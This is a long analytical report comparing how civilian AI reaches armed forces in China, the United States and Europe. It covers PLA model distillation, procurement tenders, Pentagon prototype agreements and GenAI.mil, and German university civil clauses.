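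In three cases, the researchers named the American "teacher" model whose outputs they used for training. PLA Unit 96941 used GPT-3.5. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a People's Armed Police counterterrorism laboratory, used OpenAI's InstructGPT and reported that it greatly improved their own model's performance. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku for their social media classifier. All three are experiments. Cheung notes that the North University researchers proposed their classifier for monitoring systems, but that is a much earlier stage than a tender.

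Tracing these cases to their original sources takes some care because the notes for three claims in Cheung's article appear to be misplaced. The note for the Claude case, for example, cites a paper about attacks on military command systems. A paper on classifying text with limited hardware, which fits the Claude case much better, appears under another claim.

### Unit 96941 and a paper from Notre Dame

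The trail in the Unit 96941 case leads back past OpenAI to an American university. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-3.5's short summaries of software code were used to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The paper reports that the model was comparable to GPT-3.5 at this one task.

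Two years earlier, Su and McMillan (2023), in *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, had done the same thing at the University of Notre Dame, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Their recommended model also had 350 million parameters. The English abstracts of the two papers match almost sentence by sentence. Both define a code summary, note that it is usually one sentence long, and say that ChatGPT writes them well. Both then object that using ChatGPT means sending code to an untrusted third party, and offer the same alternative. Su and McMillan found no statistically significant difference between their model and GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or conciseness, and Cheung quotes the PLA researchers as finding no significant difference on the same three qualities.

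So much overlap is hard to explain unless the PLA researchers worked from the American paper. If they did, the case is evidence that a publicly funded civilian method, as well as a commercial model's outputs, reached a military experiment.

The source of the training data also affects which controls could have mattered. Su and McMillan published their code, their trained models and their data, including about 2.15 million GPT-3.5 summaries. A military laboratory could have trained on that data without opening an OpenAI account, in which case OpenAI's customer checks would not have applied. If the laboratory itself queried GPT-3.5, those checks were relevant. The first things to look for in the military paper are therefore where its data came from and whether it cites the Notre Dame study.

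The case has less military content than the news coverage suggests. The Reuters story describes the unit as using GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code", but the abstract by You and colleagues mentions neither military nor classified code. It refers only to organisations that can't send their code to outsiders. The researchers at Notre Dame had the same concern, and they used open-source Java programs. Sending secret code to OpenAI would have defeated the purpose, so the unit was more likely testing a tool that it could later run on sensitive code inside its own network.

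The paper gives only the unit's number and a Beijing address, so even the kind of unit is in some doubt. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA assigns unit numbers beginning with 96 to that service.

The unidentified researchers gained a narrow tool. Su and McMillan's version runs on a single workstation graphics card and describes Java code about as well as GPT-3.5 does, although study participants preferred GPT-3.5's summaries by 52 per cent to 46. Su and McMillan caution that a small model trained in this way specialises in its task and should not be expected to do everything the larger model can.

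Cheung makes the stronger claim that, across the wider collection, Chinese researchers are deliberately trying to transfer step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to build. The Xidian work, which concerns chains of reasoning, supports this better than the code summaries do. Cheung also points out that Chinese journals publish one to two years after the experiments, so the papers show the minimum that Chinese laboratories can do now. The Unit 96941 case fits such a lag, since Su and McMillan collected their summaries in June 2023 and the PLA paper appeared in 2025, but we can't tell from the lag how far the work has progressed since.

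### Copying a model or compressing one

A laboratory may use distillation to copy an ability it lacks from someone else's model, or to compress a model it already has to fit on a phone, a camera or a drone. Compression is the older and more ordinary use, and Su and McMillan cite image classification as the classic example.

The two cases in the Reuters story that come closest to combat both appear to involve model compression. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones. A drone with the smaller model could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions even with its communications cut. In a 2026 study, a team at the Academy of Military Sciences compressed a target-recognition model to fit on battlefield equipment, then tested it in a simulated operation at sea involving drones,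 ships and unmanned submarines.

Both are experiments, and the maritime one ran in simulation. Reuters does not identify an American teacher model in either case. Stopping the PLA from querying American language models would probably have made little difference to them. To trace their civilian origins, an investigator would need to find out which published vision models and datasets the researchers started with.

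Chinese security researchers also use distillation in other ways. Engineers at a China Electronics Technology Group institute compressed a security model so that street cameras could identify faces in poorly lit crowds. A team that included Air Force Engineering University distilled several models into a stand-in for testing attacks. Cheung reads that work as preparation for extracting more from closed models. That is possible, but security researchers also commonly use stand-ins to test systems, including their own, for vulnerabilities.

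Cheung uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying that breaks the owner's terms of use and serves purposes the owner would not allow. Cheung suggests identifying it by which capability the laboratory distils, who is involved, and whether anyone has tried to hide the source. The technique alone doesn't show whether distillation is adversarial. Su and McMillan's experiment was nearly identical to the PLA unit's, but only the PLA unit's took place in a military laboratory.

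In the second-hand route, a Chinese company distils an American model, possibly losing its safeguards, and the PLA uses the result. Each step needs separate proof. For the first, Cheung cites a study led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest distillation, but they are weak evidence because the web is full of chatbot transcripts and a model can pick up such sentences from ordinary training data.

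The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had built Kimi K3 by distillation, which Moonshot denied in July 2026. The best evidence linking Chinese models to the PLA is in procurement tenders.

### Tenders that name a model

On 20 November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry was mainly about American companies that build Chinese models into their products, with PLA purchasing a smaller part, according to the House Select Committee on China's press release *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). IANS's news agency report *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists the procurement notices the committees found. The table combines them with dated requests that the Emerging Technology Observatory had described in April.

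| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models for a military office network, with local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui province | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| May 2025 | "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | Emerging Technology Observatory |
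| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and AI agent development on a network without internet access | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
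| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

These notices put DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM at the tender stage. The evidence for Kimi and MiniMax is slightly weaker, because the May 2026 document was a request for comments, which a buyer issues before inviting bids. The earlier Jamestown study by Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, so some DeepSeek cases also reach the award stage. None of the cases in this section has reached fielding, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. To show that a unit had fielded a model, an investigator would need something like recovered equipment, a detailed exercise report or a maintenance contract for a system in service.

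Even careful analysts can treat a request as evidence of deployment. The Emerging Technology Observatory article describes its findings as showing that the PLA "is deploying those models", although the documents it discusses are requests. Other parts of the article are cautious about adoption.

The PLA used the same words in two notices for cyber ranges, which are networks where personnel practise attack and defence, issued 16 months apart. Both times it asked for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The second notice may be for a later stage of the same purchase, or another unit may have copied the specification. It would be unwise to count them as two independent signs of demand until someone compares the buyers and project numbers.

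Model names can mislead as well. DeepSeek made its best-known 70-billion-parameter model as of May 2025 by training Meta's Llama on outputs from its own AI. If "DeepSeek-70B" refers to that model, a request that appears to name a purely Chinese product names one built on an American model. Other notices name only a family such as Qwen, which includes many models of different sizes and dates, so readers can't use them to link a purchase to a particular release or paper.

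The stated purpose matters too, because using DeepSeek in a military hospital raises different concerns from using it in a cyber-attack exercise, though both are military uses. The Observatory also found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles, and another for use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

A request for Qwen does not prove that Alibaba cooperated, just as a request for DJI drones does not prove that DJI did. American companies can also use the same models without dealing with the developer. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had not paid a Chinese model developer or made a commercial agreement with one.

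### The visits to Zhipu

The committees' evidence about Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops GLM, is of a different kind because it concerns direct contact. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees stated with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company.

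In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that a judgement is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks the corroboration for a firmer one. Here it applies only to the existence of a channel, and the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The pattern of visits would fit a sales demonstration, technical support or joint work on cyber operations.

The bureau has an obvious reason to be interested in Zhipu's products. The chairmen write in their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that a US government standards agency had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. But the PLA could have downloaded that model without meeting anyone. If the visits were about GLM, the bureau may have wanted something the weights alone don't provide, such as help adapting them or early access to a later version.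 This is speculation, and the October 2024 tender for GLM doesn't confirm it, since IANS does not link that buyer to the bureau.

The visits are also much harder to check than the tenders. The public annex on Zhipu takes up less than a page, and the report also has a classified annex. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the two Republican chairmen drew on classified briefings along with hearings and agency advisories. They were also arguing for a policy, and their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. A decision that depends on the visits therefore needs a second source, though this isn't a reason to dismiss them. Zhipu was in any case already on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled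 exports need a licence.

### Following citations through patents

Patents offer a more systematic way to trace research. An applicant or examiner lists earlier patents and papers that bear on an invention, and researchers can analyse the resulting network of citations in bulk. They can start with a civilian paper, collect every patent that cites it, and examine who owns those patents and what they are for. A citation is weak evidence of military use. It documents a connection to the earlier work, and the patent may describe a use, but a patent doesn't require anyone to build the invention.

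Two large citation studies reached different results. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022) mapped citations among AI patents in Europe and in Germany, and found little diffusion between the civilian and defence sectors in either network. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, followed computer-vision papers to the patents that cited them, and found that the number of papers linked to patents enabling surveillance grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Some of that growth must reflect the expansion of the field.

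The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Schmid and colleagues looked for movement into defence, while Kalluri and colleagues looked for surveillance. Because surveillance has a large civilian market in shops, offices and police departments, a link to a surveillance patent is not evidence of a link to an army.

The contrast between the European patents and the Chinese military papers is harder to explain and probably has several causes. Armed forces have good reasons not to patent their most sensitive work openly, and both China and Germany keep some defence patents secret. Military academics, however, publish papers to advance their careers. A unit that installs an open-weight model such as Qwen on its own server also has no invention to patent, and it leaves a trace only if someone writes a paper or posts a tender.

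Patent data also lag, because applications normally stay unpublished for 18 months and citations then take years to build up. Schmid and colleagues published in 2022, before capable open-weight language models were widely available, so their networks could not have captured the route that ChatBIT and the DeepSeek tenders took. China may also differ from Europe, since the Chinese state has spent a decade encouraging such transfers.

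How the researchers selected their material may matter most. Schmid and colleagues measured how common civilian-defence links were across a whole network, while Cheung and Reuters gathered examples of a technique they were looking for. A search for examples can turn up 80 documents even where transfer is rare, and an average across thousands of patents can obscure a few very important transfers. A fair comparison would follow one set of civilian AI papers through both Chinese defence patents and Chinese military journals over the same years. Until someone does that, a patent search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a method has stayed civilian, especially if the method is only a year or two old.

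## Comparing the American route from AI company to armed forces

The United States has no policy called military-civil fusion, but Congress and the Pentagon have spent decades making it easier for the armed forces to buy civilian technology. An American AI company can now move from a research grant to a prototype to a classified network, largely outside the normal procurement rules. The leading American model developers take part directly, which is harder to show for their Chinese counterparts.

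### Research money, prototypes and production

Research funding is the earliest stage. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) helped pay for the foundations of computing and the internet, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). In 1989 Congress gave DARPA a new way to fund research, the other transaction agreement (OTA), and later extended it to the whole Pentagon and to prototypes and production. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, is the best guide to how OTAs work.

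An OTA is a contract to which the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases, does not apply. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, including who owns the intellectual property. The company also does not have to set up a special accounting system for government work, a requirement that deters many commercial firms. A research OTA pays for work that could have both civilian and military uses. A prototype OTA pays for a proof of concept or a new military use of a commercial product, and a production OTA buys the result on a larger scale.

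To use a prototype OTA, the Pentagon has to meet at least one of four conditions: a nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part, all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, industry shares the cost, or a senior procurement official finds exceptional circumstances. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award it the production work without another competition.

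Defense Secretary Ash Carter launched the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015. The unit made routine use of these powers, aiming to sign contracts in months instead of years. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist there, noticed that the 2016 defence authorisation act let successful prototypes go straight into production, which gave start-ups a way to get from a working prototype to steady income. The unit combined this with a "commercial solutions opening", in which it publishes a problem and companies pitch solutions through slides, white papers and videos. The pitching counts as competition, so a winner can later move into production without another contest. Within about three years the unit had awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million, mostly in this way.

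Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements (OTAs) grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. Those figures include vaccines and missile defence as well as software, so they are a poor measure of AI spending. About 90 per cent of the money from 2021 to 2024 went on prototypes and the rest on production. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon doesn't systematically track the ordinary contracts that follow successful prototypes, so it can't tell how often these agreements lead to something soldiers use.

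The American route can also deliver technology that doesn't work well. Microsoft modified a commercial augmented-reality headset for the Army and received a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion. After hardware and software problems delayed the headset, the Army reduced the programme and planned a new competition.

In American procurement, "nontraditional" is a legal category, and GAO lists Microsoft in it, with $1.7 billion in OTA funding over four years. It differs from the Georgetown category of Chinese companies that report no state ownership. OTAs also go to established defense contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon, which were all among the ten largest recipients.

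### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt to build machine learning into intelligence and operations. It began with computer vision software that analysed images and video to monitor the Islamic State group. Google was one of the contractors. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the work, and the company chose not to renew its contract.

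Maven continued without Google. According to the Bulletin, Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic went on with the work, and Palantir's Maven Smart System is now a permanent military programme with long-term funding. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Google abandoned its pledge against weapons work in 2025 and later supplied the first model on the Pentagon's own chatbot platform.

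The withdrawal therefore changed who did the work but didn't end it. It may still have slowed Maven, because the Pentagon lost a leading AI company and the protests strained its relations with other companies. The Bulletin's account, written eight years later, doesn't include enough information to estimate any delay.

### The four prototype agreements of July 2025

By 2025 the Pentagon wanted to use general-purpose models and to involve their developers. In July it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It had already announced OpenAI's award in June. The companies would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps rather than just giving a single answer. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

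The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) provides much more detail. The outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence.

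The agreements also covered a large exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed, forecast where the technology was heading and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google's tasks included briefing the military on how adversaries use AI.

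Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The companies would also run training sessions and try to predict the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that asking developers to forecast the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. That is a fair objection to relying on their forecasts, but developers know things about unreleased models that an outside assessor would struggle to find out.

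OpenAI's engineers later took on a more direct role. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, the company would embed engineers with the military to help staff install and use its system, including in combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or domain. The government redacted the whole of a section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so the comparison is incomplete. (It also received two documents that asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", the subject of Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, which OpenAI and the Pentagon both describe as drafts released by mistake.)

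These papers are strong evidence of what the companies promised, but weaker evidence of what they delivered. All four agreements refer to refining models for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, reads "autonomous systems" as a commitment that is hard to reconcile with the companies' stated limits on autonomous weapons. The phrase is too general to show whether she is right, because an autonomous system could be a weapon, an unarmed drone or a software agent.

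The $200 million figures are ceilings. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award. The procurement database HigherGov still lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999 after an extension to June 2027. OpenAI may have earned more through other agreements or from work missing from the public record, but treating $800 million as the sum the four companies received would be a mistake.

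### From a prototype to a classified network

Even with a prototype agreement, a company and its product both need security approval before the model can run on a military network. The clearest record of this process comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before a Pentagon agency granted it the Top Secret facility clearance needed to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received approval for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the security grades for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified military data.

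The Pentagon was already using Claude before the July agreement. Defence and intelligence agencies started using it in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. An established contractor can thus bring a new model into military work before the model's developer has its own prototype agreement. Palantir's role in Maven is similar to that of the Chinese integrators who install DeepSeek for the PLA, except that American developers negotiate terms for the use of their models.

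The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model's security and compare its answers with human ones on realistic tasks before approving it. Anthropic can't alter the installed model, switch it off or read the prompts. It can limit military use through its contract but has no technical means of enforcing those limits. A closed American model on a classified network therefore resembles an open-weight Chinese model on a PLA server in that the developer can't see how the model is used.

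In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements to put AI on its classified networks. DW named seven companies that signed: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined them, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The agreements were for "lawful operational use". In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use.

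Anthropic was absent because it would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Claude to other models by 10 September 2026, and that Maven had switched months before. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying it had been a mistake to depend on one model. The speed of the switch suggests that a single developer has limited leverage once several others offer comparable models.

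### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's platform for everyday use of commercial AI by more than three million military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5. ChatGPT's first uses include planning, policy, logistics and administration, which means much of this is office work rather than weapons development.

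James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million people had used the platform, and about 500,000 of them used it almost every day. He said that before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mainly models built by the Air Force Research Laboratory and other in-house teams. Commercial models have therefore reached far more people than the Pentagon's own tools did.

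Officials disagree about how many people use GenAI.mil and what it can do. A day after Harper published Mazol's figure of 1.7 million people ever having used the platform, Graham (2026) reported a higher number for a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The figures conflict unless the two officials counted users differently or one number was out of date. A senior official said earlier in the year that staff had created 100,000 AI agents on the platform, but another official told Vincent in September that building agents there was impossible, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. They may mean different things by "agent", since the word can describe either a saved set of instructions or a program that acts across several systems.

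The Pentagon plans to deploy commercial models more widely on its secret and top-secret networks. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, warned that there isn't enough computing capacity for their growing use and called for models better matched to each task.

### The two systems on five criteria

The American entries in the table below mainly cover AI developers, while the public Chinese record consists largely of smaller suppliers. The table therefore compares the two routes, not matched sets of companies.

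| Criterion | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who initiates | The Pentagon publishes a problem and companies pitch solutions | A PLA unit posts a request and suppliers bid |
| What the firm gains | Negotiable terms, military briefings and a possible production award without further competition | Access to unadvertised contracts, subsidies and a better reputation |
| Whether it can refuse | Yes, but the penalty can extend well beyond the lost contract | Usually, but with little legal protection if officials insist |
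| What the public can see | Few contract terms, but audits, court records and documents released after lawsuits | Thousands of requests and awards, but little independent checking |
| How fast it moves | Agreements in months, security approval sometimes in more than a year | Small projects in months, licences for new private suppliers sometimes in years |

The buyer formally starts the process in both countries, but American companies have visible influence over what the buyer wants. The July 2025 agreements required them to advise on AI strategy. They also lobby, and the Bulletin calculated that nine AI companies with Pentagon business raised their spending on defence-related lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Chinese companies may influence the PLA too, but the tenders don't record their contacts with it.

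Money is only part of what attracts American companies to military work. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. These decision-makers considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contract rules, and preferred quick, flexible and negotiable agreements. Bowne is a lawyer in the US armed forces, and people willing to take part in such a survey may be friendlier to the military than the wider industry. Even so, the finding fits the companies' behaviour since then.

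It seems safe to say that the Pentagon makes large agreements with frontier developers, while the PLA's public AI purchases are mostly small jobs. The $2 million first committed to OpenAI was about 12 times the average for contracts with a stated price won by repeat nontraditional vendors in the Georgetown data. The four American ceilings together exceed the stated value of all the Chinese award notices in that data. However, ceilings and stated prices are different measures, and the Chinese total excludes secret contracts.

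AI companies in the United States now face harsher consequences for refusing military demands. Google gave up one contract in 2018. When Anthropic refused the government's demands in 2026, the government told federal agencies to stop using its products and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it. Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. A district court found the measures unlawful in August, but ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported the opposite outcome in a separate case a month later.

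This weakens the familiar contrast between voluntary participation in America and compulsion in China. Hegseth could threaten to use a statute to force a company to supply its technology, whereas Kania and Laskai found no Chinese law that made participation in fusion compulsory. But he didn't carry out the threat, and Anthropic was able to criticise the government publicly and win in one court. A Chinese company in the same position would have little hope of doing either. Many Chinese firms do no military work, but often because they can't get a licence, so low participation doesn't show that they are free to refuse.

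An analyst can learn more from Chinese procurement notices about demand for AI, and more from American sources about how a deal worked in practice. The PLA has advertised thousands of small AI purchases in enough detail for researchers to list what it wants. The Pentagon sends Congress an annual list of its OTAs but does not publish it, and The Intercept had to sue to learn what four of the best-known AI companies had promised. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that companies' proprietary claims may even leave the Pentagon without the data it needs to check their systems. Still, outsiders can learn things about the American system that they can't learn about China's, because GAO audits it, judges order officials to produce their records, and staff talk to reporters.

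Neither country is clearly faster. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT would soon follow Gemini onto GenAI.mil. OpenAI later promised early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), and ChatGPT arrived at the end of August. Yet the Pentagon replaced Claude on most classified systems in about six months. The PLA's short deadlines don't include the time a new supplier spends getting a licence, so a contract that looks quick in either country may follow a long period of vetting.

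### Does China draw on civilians more systematically?

The United States lacks the central direction of China's civil-military fusion policy. It has nothing equivalent to China's fusion commissions or the fusion chapter of its five-year plan. China's Seven Sons universities also send a disproportionate share of their graduates to defence companies. American universities also work with the military, and the Air Force runs an AI accelerator with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the country has no single strategy that assigns universities a role.

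The state is also more prominent as an investor in China, through its fusion funds, whereas most of the money in the United States is private. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in the Bulletin. The Chinese funds' announced total is a target accumulated over years, so it can't be compared directly with these annual amounts, but the American figures suggest that a country can finance military use of civilian technology on a large scale without a fusion plan.

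If "systematically" means that the military reliably gets the best civilian AI, the public evidence suggests that the United States is more systematic than China. Its leading developers have signed agreements, shared information and adapted their products for military networks. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. That is evidence of fielding, a stage that none of the Chinese cases traced through journals and tenders has reached. The tenders also do not show that developers such as DeepSeek take part themselves.

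China's AI companies may have closer ties to the military than outsiders can see. Baidu's joint laboratory with a state defence company and the PLA's visits to Zhipu are reasons to take that possibility seriously, and secrecy makes it hard to rule out a Chinese equivalent of the July 2025 agreements. But having a national strategy is not evidence that China's route works better than the American one, and Tang's view that the ordinary channels remain obstructed suggests that it may not.

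## Comparing the routes in Europe, Israel, Russia and Asia

Other governments also want civilian AI for their armed forces, but few have anything like China's fusion commissions or as many frontier developers to choose from as the United States. They get it mainly through public research money, universities, military service and American cloud companies. In Germany and Japan, scientists have resisted for decades by pledging to do only civilian work, and some German politicians now want to abolish those pledges.

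### Europe's research money

In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper calling for more research with both civilian and military aims. Two months later Germany's research ministry proposed closer cooperation between civilian and military institutes, with funding to encourage it. The Commission's rearmament plan of March 2025 said that the European Innovation Council and a planned fund for growing technology companies would invest in dual-use work. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) describe and oppose these plans in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*. They fear that governments will take the money from purely civilian research, a concern that Germany's university rectors share. Germany's national academy of engineering, acatech, argues instead that security-related innovation in Germany is cut off from the rest of the research system,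 so the country makes little use of what civilian researchers could offer.

Some countries already have standing arrangements between civilian researchers and the military. The Austrian Academy of Sciences and the defence ministry cooperate through a commission called MILKOM, which supports basic research of some military relevance and lets the ministry tell Academy members about unmet research needs. Companies also make agreements with each other. In February 2025, the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing announced that they would jointly develop AI models for military platforms. Both are suppliers, so the deal isn't evidence that any army has bought the result.

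Research can also shift towards military needs before an army becomes a customer. Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, looked for such a shift in Estonia, which borders Russia, after war broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014. They scored the wording of titles and abstracts in 17,952 project records from the national research database, covering 2000 to 2019. The scoring was based on a comparison set of 5,449 abstracts about war, crises and technologies with plausible military uses, and an equal number of unrelated abstracts from the same fields and years.

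Gao and Ding turned each text into a list of word weights, giving a word more weight if it is common in that text and rare elsewhere. They averaged the weights separately for the dual-use abstracts (p) and the matching civilian ones (n). The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction, d = (p − n)/‖p − n‖. A project with word weights g scores g·d/‖g‖, which is higher the more its vocabulary resembles the dual-use texts rather than the civilian ones. They built separate scores for explicit war language and for eight fields, including computer science, energy and medicine.

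After 2014, dual-use language rose faster than its earlier trend, while explicit war language did not rise. The share of projects with enough dual-use language to have ranked in the top tenth before 2014 grew by an extra 0.6 percentage points a year, or about 3 points by 2019. Of the eight fields, computer science had the largest increase in average dual-use score, from 0.0072 to 0.0091. A count of only the projects that mentioned war would probably have missed the shift. When Gao and Ding weighted projects by their funding, however, dual-use scores stepped up in 2014 and showed no clear change in trend afterwards. Explicit war language was also slightly higher on this measure, though the evidence for that is weak.

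These are changes in wording, and researchers who know that funders are worried about security may describe the same work differently. The measure also covers crises in general, so a project on preventing power cuts could score highly without any military interest. The trends rest on only 20 annual averages, and Gao and Ding don't claim that the war caused them. They report that dual-use language followed the fighting in Ukraine with a one-year lag and in perfect rank order, but over just five years. The number of recorded conflict events also jumped from 184 in 2017 to 13,157 in 2018, when they switched to a more detailed database. The records exclude classified projects and end before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so the later shift may well be larger.

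### Germany's civil clauses

A civil clause is a pledge by a university or research institute to work only for civilian or peaceful purposes. More than 70 German institutions have one, according to Altmann and colleagues. They trace the first to the Technical University of Berlin, where the occupying powers banned military research in 1946 because its predecessor had worked on the V2 rocket. Böhm (2026), in *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*, instead says Bremen became the first university with a clause in 1986. Both accounts can be right if Bremen was the first to adopt one voluntarily.

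Those who want to end the clauses mainly cite defence needs and academic freedom. CDU-Fraktion Berlin's *Verteidigungsforschung in der Mitte der Gesellschaft verankern* (2025), a resolution by the conservative group in Berlin's parliament, says the clauses hold back innovation at a time of cyberattacks and hybrid conflict. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences has also said that a clause may violate the constitutional freedom of research, depending on its wording and legal status.

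Supporters expect military money to restrict that freedom. Scientists for Future's *Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2026) warns of secrecy, publication bans, self-censorship and military funders' influence over what scientists study. It proposes keeping most military research outside public universities, which would still openly study dual use and military misuse.

In 2026 the University of Kassel debated changing its civil clause, which committed research and teaching to exclusively peaceful goals and stated that they should serve civilian purposes. According to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a statement by staff who opposed the change, a new draft dropped the reference to civilian purposes, which would allow work with the arms industry. In a ballot, 82 per cent of the students who voted wanted to keep the clause, and nearly 50 professors signed a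 petition for it. The senate voted to change it anyway on 4 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). Stephan Theobald, an engineering professor and senate member, defended the decision in a podcast episode, Universität Kassel's *Zivilklausel*, which discusses academic freedom and the university's autonomy.

One reason given for the change was that nobody can clearly separate civilian from military research any more. Stefan Stache, a trade union representative in the senate, replied that civilian goods have always had military uses, and that research should be judged by its purpose. For AI, Stache's test works well when there is a contract. If an arms company pays a university to recognise tanks in drone footage, the purpose is plain. The test is little help with an object detector that a university publishes for general use and an army later retrains. A civil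 clause can therefore prevent contracts and shared laboratories, but it can't stop armies from using openly published papers and model weights.

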